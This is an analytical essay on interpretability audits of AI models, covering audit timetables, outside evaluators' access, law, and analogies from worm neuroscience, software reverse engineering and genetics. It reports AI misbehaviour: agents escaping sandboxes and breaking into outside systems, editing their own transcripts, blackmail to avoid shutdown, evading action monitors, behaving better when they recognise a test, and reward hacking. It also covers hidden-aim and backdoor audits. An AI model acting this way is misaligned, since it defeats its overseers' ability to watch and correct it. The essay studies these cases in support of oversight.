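Judging research ideas seems to be harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE …*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

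The experts judged proposals rather than the projects' results, so a model that disagrees with them could sometimes be right. The test also covers safety research in general. Still, newer models are much better than older ones at most technical work, but they show no sign of improving on this test.

Poor judgement limits how much automation can help. If agents make a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

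1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

Suppose that running experiments and writing up labels takes 80% of the time and judging the results takes 20%. If agents did the first part instantly, the project would be only five times faster. In the table's first row, a one-off fivefold gain would raise the checked share from 1% to 5%, but the growth of models would cancel it after about eight years. Automation would change the long-run answer only if it also sped up the judging.

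Barez proposes a test that might help with this. An explanation would count as good if it let a specialist, such as a doctor using an AI system for diagnosis, spot the model's mistakes, and if a correction based on it fixed them. An agent would find that harder to game than a label score. But the plan depends on expert feedback, so some of the work would still move at human speed, and Barez presents it as a research agenda rather than a finished system.

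Automation also speeds up AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. The same agents could therefore raise both *n* and *k*, but they may well raise *n* first, because a developer can confirm a gain in capability more easily than the correctness of an explanation.

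Amodei argues that slowing development could greatly reduce the risks, even if it gained only a year or two. At the pace in the table's first row, two years without model growth would raise the checked share from 1% to 2%. The benefits of such a short slowdown would have to come from elsewhere, such as better training and testing, or time for researchers to find out whether they can trust automated checks.

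### A worm and two programs

A forecaster could also draw on the history of research into *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 nerve cells. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its wiring, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. By then, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used the wiring, along with experiments in which they killed particular cells with a laser, to work out how the worm backs away from a touch.

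Explaining the whole nervous system has taken much longer. In 2023, 37 years after the map, a team led by Andrew Leifer at Princeton University published the results of activating the worm's nerve cells one at a time and recording how others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring would predict, partly because nerve cells also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to. The worm has only about one nerve cell for every 30,000 neurons in a large AI model.

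The comparison with the worm makes AI models look somewhat harder to understand than they are. The worm's map shows which cells connect, but not how strong most connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. A model's weights include both, and the recorded arithmetic includes everything that passes between its neurons. Allowing for these differences, we would expect good explanations of isolated behaviours within a few years, which fits the circuits that researchers have already traced, but decades of work before anyone could predict the behaviour of a whole model.

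Forecasts based on reverse engineering of software are much more hopeful. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program, in June 2010. By November, analysts at the security company Symantec had worked out from its machine code that it secretly changed the speed of certain industrial motors. Finding hidden behavior like this is close to what an auditor of an AI model wants to do. Reconstructing an entire program takes longer but is feasible. Volunteers spent just under two years turning the machine code of the 1998 game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* back into readable code.

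These analysts had a big advantage because people had written both programs in separate functions, each with a purpose. The volunteers also had an exact test of success, since their code had to produce an identical copy of the game. An AI model has no original source code to recover. The closest equivalent to an exact test is Tigges and colleagues' simulation of neurons from their descriptions, which fell well short of a perfect match.

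Software is a good guide only to the extent that a model's parts have separate, describable jobs. The recent findings about neurons make it a better comparison than it was in 2023. But facts still depend on many neurons at once, and larger models use more neurons per token, which makes them more like the worm. AI models are also like the worm and the genome, and unlike the two programs, in that nobody designed them part by part. That suggests the slower histories are the better guide to explaining whole models, at least while people do the judging. None of these histories includes an automated researcher, so they can't show how much automation will change.

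### Evidence to look for

Each forecast would have to survive results that researchers could realistically obtain.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's goal for 2027 | White-box audits find most of the problems that outsiders plant in current models | Success rates stay near 15% through 2027 |
| Amodei's bet on 2030–2035 | Success rates rise with each generation of models | Rates stall or fall as models grow, or serious problems keep appearing after clean audits |
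| Nanda's doubts about high reliability | Audits keep missing planted problems, especially ones designed to evade the tools | Audits find at least 99.9% of such problems |
| Automated research makes interpretability tractable | Agents' explanations predict behaviour on inputs that somebody else chose, and models match experts at judging research | Label scores rise but predictions don't improve |
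| Decades of partial understanding, as in genomics | The checked share of leading models stays at a few percent | Trusted checks cover most of a leading model within a few years |

Some of this evidence is much easier to get than the rest. A few dozen planted problems would be enough to tell a success rate of 15% from one of 80%. Showing that audits miss no more than one problem in a thousand would take about 3,000 planted problems, with the auditors finding every one:

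ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

Even then, the 95% confidence would apply only to problems like the planted ones, so Nanda's doubts could remain after many successful audits.

Outsiders also need figures for the two growth rates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Those figures would help outsiders estimate how fast models are changing. To estimate *k*, labs would also have to report how many explanations have been checked and by what test.

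## What this means for audit timelines

An audit has to finish while somebody can still act on the result, and in 2026 that left little time. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after 69 days. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. The four models may not have come from separate training runs, since developers often make several models from one base, but an auditor still has to find out how the new version differs from the old one.

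### How long outside auditors get

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, told Axios that developers give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

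Deeper reviews can arrive too late to affect the models they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between those dates and Fable 5.2 four days after the review. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR wasn't responsible for the whole delay, because Anthropic's own report dates from August.

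Testing only the final version also misses whatever happens during development. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because it happened much earlier.

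### The access agreed in autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most like to check. This is still better than the earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal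 report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

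These periods are much longer than a few days, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

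Goodfire is the assessor best known for studying models' internals, but its independence is open to question. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Even without a deal, a company that might sell itself to the developer it is assessing has a reason not to offend that developer.

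### The legal deadlines

The laws now in force set deadlines for paperwork and incident reports, and leave the length of an audit to the developer.

| Law | Date | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety report when they release a frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce duties that began a year earlier, including testing of the riskiest models |
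| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 have to comply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for uses such as hiring begin |

The two dates in the last row are later than in the original law. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

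None of these laws requires an outsider to examine a model's internal activity before release. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model it is investigating, including the source code. Otherwise, a developer can meet every deadline in the table with behavioural tests alone.

### What white-box audits have found

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim took three days. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described training a model on invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 odd biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases whether or not doing so helped the user, and further training taught it to conceal this aim.

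Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

This was a striking success, but a small one. Even if the three successes were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as

0.05^(1/3) ≈ 37%

They weren't fully independent either, because all the teams studied the same model. The winners also combined behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how far interpretability alone would have got them. Without the training data, agents using Anthropic's newer translation method, the natural language autoencoder, won a similar game at most 15% of the time. An outside auditor who gets a model's weights but not its data should probably expect a success rate closer to theirs.

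In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons are useful for safety work on open models. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, with no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

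Their work on finetuning is more relevant to an auditor with little time. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base version, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. Some of these were backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The test may have been easier than a real case, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activity, whereas ordinary finetuning changes many things at once.

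They also examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model could easily pass a behavioural test, because it answers the questions wrongly, but white-box methods can reveal that the knowledge is still there.

An auditor who relies on labels can also pick the wrong part of a model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that fire on "green" and promote related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and suppressed one of these features, the answer changed to "Red". Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature mainly helps the model write colour codes for web pages.

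They found the same problem with several features related to desperation, in a test where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The features had similar descriptions, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers turned it up. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the influential feature out of ten groups of lookalikes. They scored each attempt as

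(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so that zero is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With only the passages that activate each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding information about which later features each one affects improved it to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. An auditor who relied on the usual descriptions would often have studied the wrong feature.

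### What recent system cards add

Developers publish a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's now include evidence from the model's internal activity. For the September 2025 card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the activity linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggested that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested.

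Researchers used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the method helped diagnose several worrying behaviours and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. This was the right precaution, but it takes time, and an auditor with only a few days might have to skip it.

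These are findings about particular behaviours. None of them amounts to a statement that a model has no hidden aims.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has adapted to this shortage of time. In the December 2026 post announcing the team's new priorities, Lindsey explains that over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer puts most of its effort into fully explaining their mechanisms.

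One reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone then has to find out what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. Researchers can often answer these questions about a single event without explaining the rest of the model.

The other main reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Lindsey cites Mythos 5.2's skill at solving problems without written steps and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If auditors can learn less from what a model writes, they need tools soon that can read its internal activity.

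The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has independent evidence for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. AISI warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. Its tests of new models since then indicate that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected.

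*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. No earlier model that AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. If it refused at the same rate in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in

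0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs. The model in this test was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. So monitoring still works for many dangerous plans, and AISI considers it useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

The July break-in shows what investigators do without white-box tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Nobody seems to have examined the main model's internals during the incident, and METR couldn't send the model new prompts afterwards.

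White-box tools might not have helped much. As Henry points out, Nanda and colleagues had written in 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with long tasks and complex environments. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That is a good argument for keeping written reasoning readable for as long as possible, and it is why a decline in monitorability matters so much.

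Some white-box monitoring may arrive well before a full explanation of any model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a reward, and describes detectors that look for it while the model works. Such a detector needs only one reliable signal, so it can be useful even if most of the model remains unexplained.

### How geneticists report what they don't know

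For decades, clinical geneticists have had to give patients answers from a partly understood genome. When a laboratory sequences a patient's genes, it usually finds variants, places where the DNA differs from the reference, and it may not be known whether a particular variant causes disease. Since 2015, most laboratories have followed American guidelines that sort variants into five classes. Sean Tavtigian and colleagues later showed that their rules for combining evidence roughly match a probability calculation.

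| Class | Chance that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Above 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 90–99% |
| Uncertain significance | 10–90% |
| Likely benign | 0.1–10% |
| Benign | Below 0.1% |

In their version, a variant starts with a 10% chance of causing disease, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Strong evidence, such as a reliable laboratory test in which the variant damages the protein, multiplies them by 18.7. Moderate evidence, such as the variant's absence from large databases of healthy people, multiplies them by 4.33. With both, the odds are

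(1/9) × 18.7 × 4.33 ≈ 9

which is a 90% chance, just enough for "likely pathogenic". The laboratory test alone would give 68%, and the variant would stay in the uncertain class.

Under the guidelines, doctors should not base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance. Such variants are common. ClinVar, a public American database where laboratories share their classifications, held more than three million variants by the end of 2024, and uncertain significance was the largest class.

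Laboratories also revise results they have already reported. Jacqueline Mersch and colleagues (2018) followed 1.45 million people who had taken a genetic test for inherited cancer risk between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory that tested them reclassified 7.7% of the distinct variants it had reported as uncertain. Of those, 91% were reclassified as benign or likely benign, and nearly all the rest as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Patients who already had a report received an amended one.

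Auditors of AI models could copy much of this by listing the parts or behaviours they had examined, sorting them by strength of evidence, and keeping a class for those they couldn't judge. Readers would learn more from a published list of uncertain findings than from a single verdict that the model had passed, and the next auditor could start from that list.

Geneticists' thresholds wouldn't transfer to AI audits. By the earlier calculation, a clean result from an audit that finds 15% of hidden aims lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to 8.6%. A geneticist would call that level of risk "likely benign", but that standard is far too relaxed for a system with millions of users, especially as the audit has hardly changed the odds.

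Reclassification is also slower than the release of new models. In the cancer study, reclassifying an uncertain variant as benign or likely benign typically took 14 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release six more models in that time. A late correction still helps a patient, whose genome stays the same for life, but a late correction about an AI model helps only if people still use that model or its successor has the same parts.

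### A full relabelling or an audit of the changes

Suppose a well-staffed audit team of ten specialists receives the weights of a model with ten million neurons and has until the next release to study them. Together they can work 80 hours a day, and each neuron takes half an hour to check, so they can check 160 neurons per working day. They can either set out to relabel the whole model or start from the previous version's labels and study only what has changed.

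| Step | Full relabelling | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Automated work | Label all ten million neurons: 3 days | Compare each neuron with its previous version and relabel those that changed: 1 day |
| Random sample, checked by hand | 1,070 labels: 7 days | 270 inherited labels: 2 days |
| Close study by hand | Ten behaviours, with 300 neurons each: 19 days | The 1,000 most changed neurons, and two behaviours that changed: 10 days |
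| Search for planted problems in copies of the model | 5 days | 3 days |
| Writing up and the developer's review | 5 days | 3 days |
| Total | 39 working days | 19 working days |

The times for manual work are based on the figure of half an hour per neuron. The other times are guesses, and a team with better tools could be much faster.

Automated labelling is a small part of either timetable. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already cheaply labelled every neuron of an 8-billion-weight model, using a labeller of the same size. Checking the labels takes most of the time, as it did for proteins.

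Anthropic's 69 days between models include about 49 working days, so either audit could finish before the next model arrived. Neither would fit into the three weeks between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. To finish before a release, auditors would need a nearly final model about four or eight weeks ahead, but some testers now get only days. The developer would probably keep training the model during those weeks, so a sensible compromise is to begin the full audit on an early version and then study only the changes in the final one.

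### What each audit could certify

| Claim | Full relabelling | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are wrong | To within three percentage points | To within six points, for inherited labels |
| Explanation of chosen behaviours | Ten | Two |
| Cause of a new behaviour | Possibly, if it is one of the ten | Often, if the cause lies in the neurons studied |
| An aim that the previous version already had | Some chance of finding it | Very little chance |
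| Absence of hidden aims | No | No |

An audit of the changes has one advantage, because the auditor can use the old version as a control. Suppose the old model cheated on 5% of tasks and the new one cheats on 25%. The auditor gives the suspect neurons their old weights and runs the tests again. If the model now cheats on 9% of tasks, the share of the increase that the auditor has traced is

(25 − 9) / (25 − 5) = 80%

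The remaining fifth comes from elsewhere, perhaps from attention heads or thousands of neurons that each changed very slightly. An auditor who looked only at the most changed neurons would not have noticed those small changes. This test shows roughly how much the audit missed, at least for the behaviour it measured.

The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the previous audit being right. If the old model had a hidden aim, the neurons behind it may not have changed, so nobody would look at them. A mistake in a protein database can survive in the same way when curators check only the new entries.

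### Where inherited labels could mislead

A neuron's label can become wrong even if none of the neuron's own weights change.

| What changed | Effect on the old label | How an auditor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | The neuron may fire on different text | Run both versions on the same text and compare activations |
| The neuron's own weights | It may fire on different text or add something else to the output | Compare the weights directly |
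| Later layers | It adds the same thing as before, but the model uses it differently | Switch it off in both versions and compare behaviour |
| Behaviour with a rare trigger | The label looks correct on ordinary text | Compare the weights, or look for text that causes a difference |

The third case is the hardest to find on a large scale, because the feature's trigger and action haven't changed, only its place in the model's behaviour. The two "green" features differed in this way. Their descriptions were nearly the same, and the researchers could tell them apart only by what each one affected later in the model.

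Errors of this kind would build up from one release to the next. If a fraction *w* of the original labels are wrong, and a further fraction *d* of the correct ones silently become wrong with each update, the share still correct after *k* updates is

(1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)^*k*

With *w* at 20% and *d* at 2%, the share falls from 80% to 72% after five updates (about a year at Anthropic's pace) and to 65% after ten. Nobody has measured *d* for a commercial model. The random sample of 270 inherited labels would give a rough estimate, but it is too small to detect a two-point change in a single update, so auditors would have to combine samples from several releases.

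A full relabelling removes these accumulated errors, but not the errors that the labeller makes every time. It is also the only option when a developer trains a model from scratch, because the new neurons have no earlier versions for comparison. A reasonable rule would therefore be to audit each newly trained base model in full and to audit only the changes after each update. Each label should also carry a note of which model version someone last tested it on, similar to the evidence codes in the Gene Ontology, so that auditors can tell recently tested labels from those copied across several versions.

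Suppose a developer releases five versions of one base model in a year. One full audit and four audits of only the changes would take 39 + 4 × 19 = 115 working days, compared with 195 for five full audits. A team of ten could cover two such developers if their releases didn't coincide. But if Goodfire is right in guessing that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, each team would need more than one in fifteen of them.
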